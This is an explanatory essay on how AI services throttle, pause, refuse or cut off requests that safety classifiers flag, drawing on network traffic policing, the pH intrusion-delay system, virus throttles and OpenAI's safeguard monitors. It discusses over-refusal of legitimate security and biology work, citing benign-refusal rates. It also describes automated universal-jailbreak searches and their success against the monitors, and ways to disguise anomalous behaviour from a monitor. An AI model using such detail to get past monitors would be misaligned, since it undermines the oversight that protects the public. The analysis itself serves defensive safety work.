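# Throttling versus cutting off: how AI services respond to suspicious use

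## Delaying and discarding, in networks and in AI services

Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to large AI models and run automated checks to catch dangerous uses, such as breaking into computers or making biological weapons. When a check flags a request, the company can slow the answer down, pass the request to a weaker model, refuse it, or stop serving the user. Computer network operators face an older version of this problem. When a customer sends more traffic than the operator has agreed to carry, the operator can delay the excess or discard it.

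Suppose a security engineer at a hospital fixes a known flaw in the software on its servers, then asks an AI model for a short program that triggers the flaw on a test machine, to check whether the fix worked. Her request is legitimate, but it looks much like one from someone who wants to break into the hospital, and an automated check flags it. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* tells users that they can all get help with patching known problems, but that safety checks may interrupt "exploit validation", which is roughly what she is doing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced a model able to find and exploit unknown flaws unaided, warned that extra checks can sometimes "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity".

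A wait of a few seconds would hardly bother the engineer. A weaker model might write her a test that doesn't work, a refusal would set her back an afternoon, and a suspended account could hold up her whole team. But an attacker could have typed the same words, and the company has to choose one response without knowing which of them did.

### The token bucket

Networks carry data in small units called packets. *An Architecture for Differentiated Services* (Blake, Black and colleagues, 1998) defines the two ways a network can respond when a stream of packets exceeds an agreed limit. Shaping delays packets until the stream fits the limit, and policing discards the packets that don't fit. Both can use the same measuring device, the token bucket.

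The bucket holds permits, which network engineers call tokens. New tokens arrive at a fixed rate until the bucket is full, and a packet can leave only by using some up. Kanuparthy and Dovrolis, in *ShaperProbe*, charge one token per bit, so that a long packet costs more than a short one, but one token per packet makes the arithmetic easier. (AI engineers also use the word "token", for the word-pieces in which a model reads and writes text. The two kinds have nothing to do with each other.)

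Suppose a bucket holds 20 tokens and gains 10 a second, and each packet uses one token to pass. If 50 packets arrive at once when the bucket is full, 20 go straight through under either method and empty it. The policer discards the other 30. The shaper queues them and releases one every tenth of a second as new tokens arrive, so the last one leaves after three seconds. Starting from a full bucket, at most 20 + 10*t* packets can leave in *t* seconds, which is exactly 50 for three seconds.

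The shaper can do this only if its queue has room for 30 packets. With room for 12, it would have to discard 18. Blake and colleagues point out that a policer is a shaper whose queue has room for few or no packets, so the difference between the two methods is more a matter of degree than their names suggest.

The shaper and the policer also end up doing the same thing if the excess never stops. Delay can absorb a burst, but it only postpones discarding when the excess is sustained. Suppose packets keep arriving at 15 a second at the same full bucket. The bucket is empty after four seconds, and the policer starts discarding. The shaper queues the excess for another six seconds, until its queue of 30 is full. From then on, it also has to discard five of every 15 packets.

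A shaper needs memory for its queue and delays packets, while a policer does neither. But in *An Internet-Wide Analysis of Traffic Policing*, Flach, Papageorge and colleagues measured far more packet loss on policed connections than on others.

### Why a lost packet is rarely lost

The sender usually repairs those losses, which limits the damage. Much of the internet's traffic runs over the Transmission Control Protocol, or TCP. Under the current standard, set out in Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, the sender numbers its data so that any gap can be detected, and it sends the missing piece again.

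Discarding a packet relieves the network at once and also leads the sender to slow down, without anyone sending it a message. *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks* (Xu, Ha and colleagues) specifies the method that Linux, Windows and Apple systems use by default. When the sender detects a loss, it must immediately reduce the amount of data it keeps in transit, normally to about 70% of the previous amount, and it then builds back up.

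In the example, then, all 50 packets probably arrive in the end under either method. What differs is mostly where the waiting happens: in the shaper's queue, or at the sender, which has to notice the gap and try again. (A live phone call is an exception, since a sound that arrives a second late is useless.)

An AI service has no comparable mechanism. If it refuses the engineer's request, she has to work out why and try rewording it, which may not work. If it stops a long task halfway, there is no numbering scheme to show which steps are missing or whether it is safe to repeat them. And a company that suspects an attack wants the attacker to fail, not to resend the same request more slowly.

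### How an answer reaches the user, and where a check fits in

A language model writes its answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time, choosing each based on the ones before. A full answer takes a while, so services usually stream it, showing each piece as the model produces it. As *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) points out, users therefore see parts of an answer before anything has checked them.

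In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) explain that if a service checks only complete answers, it must either show users unchecked text or make everyone wait. They built a monitor that scores each token as it appears and ends the answer once the number of harmful tokens reaches a preset threshold. A lower threshold stops harmful answers sooner but interrupts more innocent ones. On their test data, the monitor read an average of the first 18% of each answer and was nearly as accurate as a check of the full text.

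A service can check an answer while the model writes it without adding much delay. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a checker that reads sentence by sentence. The average answer in its tests had 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model stopped writing for every check, the checks would add 576 milliseconds. But the model can write the next sentence while the checker reads the last one, so the service is in effect running a shaper with a queue one sentence long. At 50 tokens a second, a ten-token sentence takes 200 milliseconds to write, so each check finishes well before the next sentence does, and only the final check adds any delay.

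A service that sends tokens out without such a queue has less time to check them. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the time a check takes by the time the model needs per token. If the result is below one, the check finishes before the next token goes out. The smaller of two Llama 3 models from Meta took 9.8 milliseconds per token and the larger took 99.2, so a 36-millisecond check would finish in time on the larger model but let three extra tokens through on the smaller.

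Automated systems called classifiers do this checking by estimating whether a request, an answer or a model's internal activity looks harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the company's classifiers as smaller AI systems, separate from the model they guard. A classifier can check a request before the model starts answering, but some requests only reveal their purpose once the answer begins, and some answers look innocent to a reader who doesn't know the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore had a classifier read the request together with the answer as the model wrote it. Human testers found serious vulnerabilities at roughly half the rate they did with an older system that judged the two separately.

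They also applied very simple classifiers, called probes, to the numbers the model computes internally as it produces each token. Because the model has already computed these numbers, a probe adds almost no computation. They trained the probes on averages over neighbouring tokens so that a spike at one token would not cause a whole answer to be flagged.

OpenAI considers an account's recent activity as well as its current request. After enough cybersecurity or biology requests that look risky, it may temporarily run extra checks on everything the account sends. An engineer who tests software for a living could send enough of these requests in a morning to trigger the checks.

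### Why most flags are wrong

A false positive is a legitimate request or action that a classifier flags as harmful. Even a good classifier usually produces many false positives relative to its correct flags, because most users are honest.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which a hundred are harmful. Its classifier catches 95 of the hundred and wrongly flags only one legitimate request in a thousand. That is a good classifier by most standards, but it still flags about 1,000 legitimate requests a day, so more than nine flags in ten are false. For half its flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag only about one legitimate request in ten thousand. These figures are invented, but most flags will be false whenever misuse is much rarer than the classifier's mistakes.

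Real systems now flag few requests. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system silently on Anthropic's traffic, it flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. At that rate, it would flag 500 of the million requests in the invented example. Even if those included all hundred harmful requests, 400 would be mistakes.

How much this matters depends on what happens after a request is flagged. Cunningham and colleagues screen all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute, then examine whatever it flags with one that uses more. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Refusing a tenth of all requests would drive customers away, but giving a tenth of them a second automated check is tolerable because users mostly won't notice. Mistaken flags at the first stage therefore do little harm.

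Screening is also easier at the second stage because harmful requests are less rare. In the example, about one in twelve of the 1,095 flagged requests is harmful, compared with one in ten thousand of all requests. If a second classifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would pass on about 90 harmful requests and one legitimate one. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because two classifiers trained on similar data will probably misclassify the same requests, and the hospital engineer's request is the kind both would get wrong.

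### Too much demand, or the wrong kind

The network analogy can mislead because a token bucket responds to overload, meaning more demand than the operator can serve or has agreed to serve, while a safety classifier responds to an anomaly, meaning demand that looks suspicious. The token bucket measures only how fast packets arrive. In the example above, the twenty-first packet is no more suspect than the twentieth; it just came when the bucket was empty. A classifier can flag a single request even when the service has plenty of spare capacity.

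Delay alone fixes overload, because the queue drains and everybody gets served. But a suspicious request is just as suspicious after a delay, unless something has happened in the meantime. Real triggers sometimes combine load and suspicion. Kanuparthy and Dovrolis note that internet providers may shape the traffic of one application, such as the file-sharing program BitTorrent, which limits load but targets a particular kind of use. OpenAI's account-level trigger counts requests that already look risky. An account that sends an enormous number of harmless requests is still an overload problem, which an ordinary rate limit will handle.

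So if delay is to help against an anomaly, it has to do something that a queue doesn't do. There are two candidates.

Throttling can make each attempt take longer. A login page that waits one second after every wrong password barely inconveniences someone who mistyped, but it limits a program guessing against that account one try at a time to 86,400 guesses a day. The service doesn't have to identify who is guessing. The delay works only if the attacker needs many attempts, since an attacker who needs only one answer will wait for it.

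A delay can also give the company time for a more careful check. The wait has no other benefit here, so the company should keep it as short as possible. The check can stop even a single harmful answer, provided that it is more accurate than the first flag and can lead to a refusal. If it nearly always gives the same result as the first flag, the company has delayed honest users for very little benefit.

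### The ladder of responses

With those purposes separated, the possible responses to a flag can be put in rough order of severity:

- Throttling: the company deliberately lowers the rate at which it serves a user or process, without ending the service. The engineer gets her test program, but slowly.
- Hold: the output pauses while a further check decides whether it may continue. She waits, and then either the answer resumes or she gets nothing more.
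- Fallback: a less capable model answers the flagged request. She gets a program that may or may not trigger the flaw. If the company makes her answer worse without telling her, that is hidden degradation, and she may conclude that the hospital's fix worked when in fact the test was bad.
- Refusal: the company declines this one request, and she keeps her access.
- Cut-off: the company ends an answer, a conversation or a task already under way. She may be left with half a program, or with a test machine in an unknown state if she had handed the job to an agent, an AI model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line.
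- Suspension: the company removes access for an account, an organisation or all users of a model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* allows for temporarily shutting out an entire organisation if it has not given its users separate identifiers, so her colleagues could lose access over a request they never saw.

Shaping corresponds most closely to throttling, and policing to refusal. Suspension is more like disconnecting the customer from the network. These responses are only roughly ordered by severity, since an hour's throttling may harm an urgent job more than an immediate refusal that sends the engineer to another tool. A hold is different in kind because it must end with either the answer continuing or the company choosing another response.

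## The case for slowing: evidence from networks and computer security

By 2000, commercial products that detected break-ins could also respond to them by ending a connection, killing a program or blocking messages from a whole network. Few organisations could risk using these responses. Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, explained that alarms are sometimes false and that a wrong response could disconnect a legitimate user's computer from the network.

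They didn't expect better detectors to solve this. Legitimate users keep doing new things, and normal behavior changes whenever someone joins the staff or installs a program. Some actions are also ambiguous, since an administrator doing her job and an intruder breaking in can make the same edit to a system's settings. The hospital engineer's test program is ambiguous in much the same way. So they looked for a response that would do little damage when the alarm was false.

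Delay suits this purpose because its length can grow with the evidence. A short delay is usually imperceptible, whereas a long one makes other software time out, which in effect ends the program. Until that point, an administrator can still reverse the response by letting the delayed action go ahead. Under this approach, they wrote, "occasional false alarms are not problematic, because they have small impact".

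The classifier in the earlier example wrongly flagged about 1,000 legitimate requests a day. Delaying each by one second would add up to about 17 minutes of waiting a day across all honest users. If each refusal instead set a user back an afternoon, as it might the hospital engineer, the total would be about 1,000 afternoons a day.

### What discarding costs on the internet

Flach and colleagues studied what happens when networks discard traffic instead of delaying it. They sampled connections from most of the servers that deliver Google's content, including YouTube videos, for seven days in September 2015. The sample held about 270 billion packets, sent to users in 28,400 networks.

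The researchers couldn't see inside the internet providers' equipment, so they inferred policing from the pattern of packet losses. For each transfer, they estimated the provider's limit as the average speed between an early loss and a late one. They then checked whether the connection had lost packets whenever it went over that limit and almost never when it stayed below.

A crowded router can produce a similar pattern when its queue overflows, but the delay rises before the losses start because packets wait longer as the queue fills. A policer has no queue, so the researchers treated a rise in delay as a sign that something else had caused the loss. In laboratory tests, their method correctly classified 93% of policed traffic and more than 99% of traffic with other kinds of loss. In the real data, the limits they inferred for each provider clustered around a few speeds, most of which matched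 data plans the provider advertised.

The results by region are below, starting with the region where policing raised the loss rate by the largest factor. A transfer here is one request and its response, and a lossy transfer has at least 15 losses.

| Region | Loss rate when not policed | Loss rate when policed | Share of lossy transfers policed | Share of all transfers policed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
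| North America | 1.0% | 22.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Europe | 1.3% | 20.4% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| Australia | 1.8% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| South America | 2.3% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| Asia | 2.9% | 24.9% | 6.6% | 1.3% |
| Africa | 4.1% | 27.5% | 6.2% | 1.3% |

Policing was rare, but where it occurred, packet loss averaged six times the normal rate, according to the abstract by Flach and colleagues. The regional figures in their slides imply a larger gap, from about seven times the normal rate in Africa to more than twenty times in North America. The two summaries may average the data differently.

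The losses are so heavy partly because of the token bucket. A full bucket lets the sender start fast, and TCP uses that early speed to estimate what the connection can carry. When the bucket empties, the permitted speed drops, often by more than half and in a tenth of cases by a factor of ten or more. A sender that cuts its rate by 30% each time needs seven cuts to get down to a tenth, and until then it keeps sending packets that the policer will discard.

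Viewers notice the effects of policing. Among the worst-affected videos, policed playback spent up to 200% more time frozen while waiting for data than unpoliced playback at the same average speed. Policing also wastes network capacity, because providers carried packets across the internet and then discarded them. Google had to resend about 20% of the data on policed connections, compared with 2% on others.

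Flach and colleagues recommend that providers shape traffic instead, or at least configure their policers better and tell content companies the limits, so that YouTube, for example, can choose a video quality that fits. Senders can help by spacing packets evenly instead of sending them in bursts, a technique called pacing. The researchers also changed how Linux resends data after a loss, so that it no longer sends at twice the permitted rate while recovering. This cut median loss rates by 10 to 20%, and Linux adopted the change.

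The sixfold figure compares policed connections with unpoliced ones, not with shaped connections under the same limit. It measures the harm from discarding packets, but not how much of that harm a provider would avoid by delaying them instead. Google also had an interest in the result, since it pays to resend the lost packets. Still, the customers in this study had done nothing suspicious. They had only exceeded a speed limit, and discarding packets was a wasteful way to enforce it.

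### Asking senders to slow down early

A network can also signal senders to slow down before it runs out of room. In random early detection, a router tracks the average length of its queue. It forwards every packet until the average passes a threshold, then discards a few at random, and a larger share as the queue grows. Each loss prompts a TCP sender to slow down, so some senders back off before the queue can overflow. Heavier senders are more likely to lose a packet because they have more packets in the queue.

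Explicit congestion notification does the same job, but the router marks a packet instead of discarding it, so nothing has to be sent again. The receiver reports the mark to the sender, which slows down as if the packet had been lost. But the sender, the receiver and the router all have to support the method.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, treats such early action as best practice. Baker and Fairhurst (2015), in *IETF Recommendations Regarding Active Queue Management*, strongly recommend that network devices everywhere adopt active queue management, the family of methods that includes random early detection. They also urge work on protecting the internet from senders that don't respond enough to congestion signals.

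These methods work so well with TCP because the sender cooperates. An intruder won't slow down voluntarily, so a security system has to impose the delay itself.

### pH: delaying programs that behave oddly

Somayaji and Forrest built a system that did this inside a single computer. They called it pH, for "process homeostasis", after the way the body keeps its temperature and chemistry stable through constant small corrections.

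A running program, or process, has to go through the operating system to open a file, send data or start another program. Each request it makes is a system call. pH was a modification to Linux that monitored the system calls of every process on the machine.

pH first learned what was normal for each program. For every call, it recorded which call came just before, which came two before, and so on, usually up to five back. If a program opened a file, checked the file's details and then loaded it into memory, pH would store the pairs "open, then check", "check, then load" and "open, then load two calls later". Once new pairs had largely stopped appearing, pH treated these pairs as the program's normal profile. From then on, it counted any call that formed a pair outside the profile as an anomaly.

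One anomaly means little, because honest programs sometimes do new things. But Somayaji and Forrest had found that attacks tend to produce several anomalies close together. So pH counted the anomalies among a process's last 128 calls and set the delay by a formula:

delay per call = *f* × 2^*n* hundredths of a second

Here *n* is the number of recent anomalies and *f* is a setting, which was 4 in the experiments. The delay applied to every call, normal or not, as long as *n* was above zero. One recent anomaly added 0.08 seconds to each call, four added 0.64 seconds, ten added 41 seconds, and twenty would have added nearly 12 hours. As the process returned to normal behaviour, old anomalies dropped out of the count and the delay shrank.

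At that setting, even a single anomaly slowed 128 calls in a row, for a total of about ten seconds, long enough for a user to notice. A later version of pH used a quarter of the delay by default.

### Three attacks

Somayaji and Forrest tested pH against three ways of gaining full control of a Linux machine.

The first was a backdoor in SSH, a program for logging in to a computer remotely. The backdoor let anyone who knew a secret password enter any account. Using it produced five anomalies across two processes. pH slowed the connection considerably, but the intruder still got in.

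The second attack took over SSH by sending it more data than it had reserved memory for. The attack produced four anomalies and gave the attacker a command line with full control of the machine. Every system call made from that command line took an extra 0.64 seconds. The researchers thought, rather optimistically, that this delay might persuade an attacker that the break-in wasn't working.

The third attack exploited a flaw in Linux through the mail program sendmail. One process produced 47 anomalies, and the resulting delays of at least two hours effectively stopped the attack. To stop a more patient attacker, Somayaji and Forrest suggested killing any process that pH had delayed for a long time, such as 30 minutes.

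Delay alone therefore stopped only one of the three attacks, the one on sendmail. A separate rule stopped the two SSH attacks. Once a process had behaved anomalously, pH refused any request from it to switch to running another program, such as a command line. That rule was useless against the sendmail attack, which didn't need to make such a request. So pH needed both responses to stop all three attacks, and the attacks that got past the delay needed only a few unusual steps.

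The refusals caused trouble too, because a false alarm could make an innocent program fail. Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, replaced them with a two-day pause, which is closer to a hold than to throttling. An administrator could use the time to investigate. If the alarm was false, a user could cancel the pause and the program would resume where it had stopped.

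His summary table covers nine attacks, two of which he assessed from old recordings instead of live tests. The ordinary delays alone stopped two of the nine, and the two-day pause stopped another six. The ninth attack overwrote files by running a printing program 1,001 times, and nearly every run produced only two anomalies. By default, pH would soon have accepted this pattern as normal. Even with a much higher threshold for accepting it, the delays would have added less than an hour to the whole attack.

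### Living with pH

Somayaji and Forrest measured how much pH slowed a computer by monitoring every system call, with its delays turned off. Monitoring added about 4.7 millionths of a second to simple calls, most of which normally took less than two. Starting a small program through a command shell took almost twice as long. But programs spend most of their time on things other than system calls, so larger tasks slowed much less. Compiling the Linux kernel took 727 seconds instead of 702, a slowdown of about 4%. A search through the whole file system took about 10% longer, and the video game Quake 2 ran at practically the same speed.

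The researchers also ran pH on their own computers with the delays turned on. Small system programs, such as the one that handles logins, settled into a stable profile within a day or two and then caused few anomalies. Large programs such as the Netscape browser usually never settled, so pH neither delayed nor protected them.

The worst problems came from programs that make huge numbers of repetitive calls. A desktop clock or battery monitor could build up a profile quickly, before pH had recorded the full range of its behaviour. If the user then moved a window, the program would behave slightly differently and pH would slow it down. Such a delay is mild only if nothing else is waiting for the program. A slow clock was a minor nuisance, but pH also slowed the X server, which controls the screen, for the same reason, and this could freeze the user's entire session or leave the video hardware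 in an inconsistent state. The researchers could avoid most of this by starting and stopping the X server a few times during training.

By the time of Somayaji's dissertation, the false alarms had become manageable. With cautious settings, a user had to intervene as rarely as once every five days, and with aggressive ones, once or twice a day. This was partly because pH now acted on anomalies only after a program's profile had gone a week without changing, and at least 70% of the programs that ran on a machine never reached that point.

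He also described how an attacker could exploit pH's delays. The attacker could send a web server random data to make it behave unusually, and pH would then slow the server down for everyone. If a frustrated administrator switched pH off, the attacker could use a real vulnerability. An attacker who knew a program's normal profile could also hide an unusual call among ordinary ones. In a simplified version of pH that looked only one call back, three extra calls were enough to disguise a backdoor. Looking further back made the disguise harder to build, but not impossible.

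### The virus throttle

The virus throttle applied the same idea to a narrower problem, and it worked better. It targeted worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers with little human help. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson observed that an infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. A healthy machine makes fewer connections, and many of them are to machines it has contacted recently. He proposed limiting only the rate of connections to new machines.

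Twycross and Williamson (2003) built a virus throttle at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories and described it in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*. Their program kept a list of up to five machines that the computer had recently contacted. Connections to those machines went through immediately, however frequent they were. Once the list was full, a connection to any other machine had to join a queue, and the throttle released one destination from the queue each second. They delayed connections instead of dropping them because a mistake would then usually cause a legitimate program only a barely noticeable wait, a reason already given by Somayaji and Forrest, whose work they cite.

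The throttle also used the queue to detect worms. Under normal use the queue rarely held more than a handful of requests, because a legitimate program soon stops trying to connect to new machines and the queue drains. A worm keeps trying, so its queue grows. When the queue reached 100 requests, the throttle blocked all further connection attempts from that computer.

If a worm tries 20 new machines a second, one request leaves the queue each second and 19 stay, so the queue should fill in a little more than five seconds. When Twycross and Williamson ran a harmless test worm at that speed, the throttle stopped it after 5.44 seconds, by which time it had made five connections. At 100 attempts a second, the throttle took 0.91 seconds to stop it. The throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm that spread widely in 2001, after a quarter of a second and one connection. A version of the throttle for another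 type of traffic stopped the even faster SQLSlammer worm in 0.02 seconds, before it made any connections.

They also released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 vulnerable machines. Without throttles, it infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or a half of the machines made little difference. With throttles on three-quarters, the worm reached only about half the machines in the same time, and it still hadn't reached all of them after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it couldn't spread at all. A throttle stops a computer from infecting others but doesn't protect the computer it runs on, so throttles did little to slow the spread until most machines had one. The worm's traffic fell even when fewer machines had throttles, by about a quarter when a quarter of them did and by more than half when half did.

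There was less evidence on how the throttle affected honest users. Researchers who ran it on their own machines reported no problems. Twycross and Williamson also fed recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's internal network through a simulated throttle, which passed most of it without delay and never misidentified legitimate traffic as a worm. They described these results as preliminary, and larger trials were still under way.

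A worm that tried only one new machine each second would have escaped the throttle, because it would never have built up a queue. It could still have tried 86,400 machines a day. But even a worm built to avoid the throttle would have spread far more slowly than Nimda, giving people time to notice it and respond.

### Failed logins and lockouts

When someone types a wrong password, a login system can delay the next attempt, or it can disable the password after a certain number of failures.

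The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a hard limit in the end. Services must disable a password or other login method after at most 100 consecutive failures on one account. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, so 100 guesses have a one in 10,000 chance of success. The limit is a compromise, because a lower one would reduce that chance but force more legitimate users to go through account recovery.

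A hard limit also lets an attacker lock people out of their accounts by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. If a company disabled accounts after five failed logins, anyone with a list of its usernames could lock out the entire staff in a few minutes.

NIST suggests several ways to make this less likely, including making users wait longer after each failure as the account approaches its limit, for example from 30 seconds up to an hour. If the wait reached an hour after the tenth failure and stayed there, the hundredth would come nearly four days later. The real user would probably log in at least once in that time, and NIST advises services to disregard earlier failures after a successful login.

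The real user may also face some of those waits, though, if the service can't tell her apart from the attacker. NIST therefore also suggests using tests to screen out automated programs and checking whether an attempt fits the user's usual location, timing and browser. For fingerprints and other biometrics, it requires a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt after five failures, or after ten if the system can detect fakes. After 50 failures, or 100 with fake detection, the system must turn off biometric login and offer another method if the user has already set one up.

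### Many fast actions

These security systems all move from delay to a harsher response if the suspicious behavior continues. The virus throttle blocks connections when its queue is full, NIST's limit disables the password, and Somayaji and Forrest proposed killing processes that stayed delayed for too long. Delay comes first because it can show, with little disruption, whether a harsher response is needed. Most false alarms end during the delay, when the clock program returns to normal or the user remembers her password, while attacks usually continue.

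As with password guessing, slowing works when the harm requires many actions in a short time. A worm has to contact many machines to spread. The intruder who used the SSH backdoor needed only one login, and pH's delay just made him wait a little longer.

Throttling also depends on honest use staying well below the limit. Williamson and Parry write in *Virus throttling for instant messaging* that throttling works well if the traffic of a spreading virus differs significantly from normal traffic. People seldom contact several new machines every second or mistype a password 50 times in a row, so a limit can be strict without affecting them much. When normal use reaches the limit, as it did with the X server, even a system built around small corrections can freeze someone's screen.

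## Slowing in AI services: pausing the output for a further check

Delay by itself does little to stop someone who needs only one good answer from an AI model. OpenAI still delays some answers to give a slower, more careful checker time to read them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also began pausing some answers partway through.

### From the first signal to the verdict

OpenAI introduced this mid-answer hold with GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. The hold works on Sol, the most capable model, and on Terra, but not on Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on these models, describes how it works.

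Suppose the hospital engineer asks Sol for her test program. As Sol writes, activation classifiers read its internal numbers, or activations, much as the probes built by Cunningham and colleagues do. The classifiers look for patterns suggesting that Sol may be about to write something harmful. If they find one, the service pauses the text it is sending her while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is, the service blocks the rest of the answer. Otherwise, it resumes sending the text.

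The same idea produces different activations in different models, so OpenAI trains and tunes separate classifiers for each one. It uses the hold only for what it calls higher-risk uses, which it doesn't define further.

Reading activations may let the service stop before the model has written the harmful part. But if the service pauses in the middle of an answer, it can't take back text the user has already received. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers who build products on its models, describes a stricter version in which the user sees no part of the answer until it has passed the check. OpenAI calls this an "initial, lower-consequence intervention" for a user who may be violating its policies.

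The stricter version can take much longer. At 50 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds to write. Normally the user can start reading almost at once, but if the service has to check the complete answer first, she waits 20 seconds plus the time the check takes. OpenAI advises developers to show a loading spinner during the wait. SentGuard, which checks one sentence at a time, needed to hold back only the latest sentence, but it used a small, quick model that had to finish each check in a fraction of a second.

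OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company kept the hold that September for Astra, its first model rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later that month, has the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI doesn't always pause the output before it intervenes. Some business customers have an agreement that OpenAI won't retain their data. If one of their requests to OpenAI's most capable cybersecurity models looks suspicious, the service may return an error partway through the answer.

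### The monitor behind the pause

A second system scans every conversation, including those with Luna, and has two tiers. The first is a fast classifier that only checks whether the topic is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, so it could flag a student's question about viruses as readily as a request for a weapon. Sol and Terra have two kinds of topic classifier. One reads activations, and the other is an updated version of the kind used on earlier models. If any classifier flags the content, OpenAI sends it to the second tier.

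The second tier is a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It checks which part of a list of threats, if any, applies to the answer, and blocks answers in the high-risk categories. Conversations that trigger the activation classifiers also go to the safety reasoner.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* explains that the company's safety reasoner takes a lot of time and computing power, so smaller classifiers select the content it checks. In some cases the reasoner runs alongside the main model so that the user doesn't have to wait, and the service intervenes later if the reasoner finds something unsafe. The user may therefore see part of a harmful answer before the check finishes. The pause on Sol and Terra reduces this risk.

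The safety reasoner also applies different limits to different users. OpenAI blocks ordinary users from some work that is often legitimate, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus or searching for software flaws on a large scale. Researchers and security staff whom OpenAI has vetted can do more of this work, though the monitor still scans their conversations.

Security staff would call the hospital engineer's program a proof-of-concept exploit. In a test OpenAI reported, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such programs under standard access, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the company's programme for approved defenders. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 5% and 90%. These figures include refusals by the model itself, so they don't measure the monitor's effect alone. But if the engineer has standard access and her answer pauses, she will probably end up with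 nothing, and an immediate refusal would have saved her the wait. The pause is more useful to someone whose question merely resembles a dangerous one, such as a student asking how a famous attack worked.

### How much the monitor catches

OpenAI tested the two tiers together on GPT-5.6 and published their recall, which is the share of high-risk examples that the system flagged.

| Part of the conversation | Biology | Cybersecurity |
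|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Model's answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

So the system missed about one in 20 of the biology examples and one in five of the cybersecurity examples. The tests were deliberately hard, mixing borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators particularly wanted the system to catch, and invented examples of behaviour that hadn't appeared in real use. Specialists in the two fields checked the examples. The results don't show what share of real misuse the monitor catches, because real attempts may be cruder and easier to spot, or may use tricks that the test didn't include.

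In the table, reading both the prompt and the answer also appears to help much more in biology than in cybersecurity. This assumes that all three rows come from the same conversations and that the overall row counts a case as caught if the system flags either part, which OpenAI doesn't spell out. If misses on the prompt and misses on the answer were independent, the system would miss only about 1% of biology cases and 5% of cybersecurity cases, but it missed 5% and 19%. In cybersecurity, adding the prompt raised recall by less than one percentage point over reading the answer alone, so the two readings mostly missed the same cases. That would make sense if the hard cases are like the engineer's request, where both the question and the answer look like ordinary security work.

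Determined attackers test the system harder than a fixed set of examples does. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on many different requests without being rewritten. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can each take hundreds of steps. With blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

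That zero applies to a single attack that OpenAI already knew about. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact over long tasks. OpenAI worked on fixes for those reported to it, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Unlike a real attacker, the institute's testers could read the safety reasoner's written reasoning and the exact wording of its policy.

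The monitor can still catch what the main model lets through. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of Astra's successor that rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when the separate classifiers were off. With the full production safeguards on, every version that SecureBio tested refused the task. OpenAI later fixed the model as well, but until then nearly all the protection came from the outer system.

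### The missing figures

OpenAI has not published how long a pause usually lasts, or how often the service pauses or blocks a legitimate answer. Its notices to users mention only "extra time".

These omissions make the recall figures hard to use. A monitor that flagged every conversation would have a recall of 100%. In the earlier example of a million requests a day with a hundred harmful ones, a monitor with a recall of 80.6% would catch about 81 of the harmful ones. But the effect on legitimate users depends on how many of their 999,900 requests it also flags and how many of those it blocks rather than delays, and outsiders can't work out either number.

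OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, but can also get in the way of harmless users. The tenfold figure includes activity that may have been harmless, so it doesn't measure how much of the increase came from stopping attackers.

The nearest thing to a false-positive rate comes from SecureBio's test of biology requests, which OpenAI reported with Astra's release. The test covered the model and its safeguards together:

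| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Benign requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra therefore refused about 47 of every 1,000 benign requests, compared with 10 for Sol, but it also refused about 167 more of every 1,000 harmful ones. Benign requests vastly outnumber harmful ones in real traffic, so the additional benign requests Astra refuses could easily outnumber the additional harmful ones.

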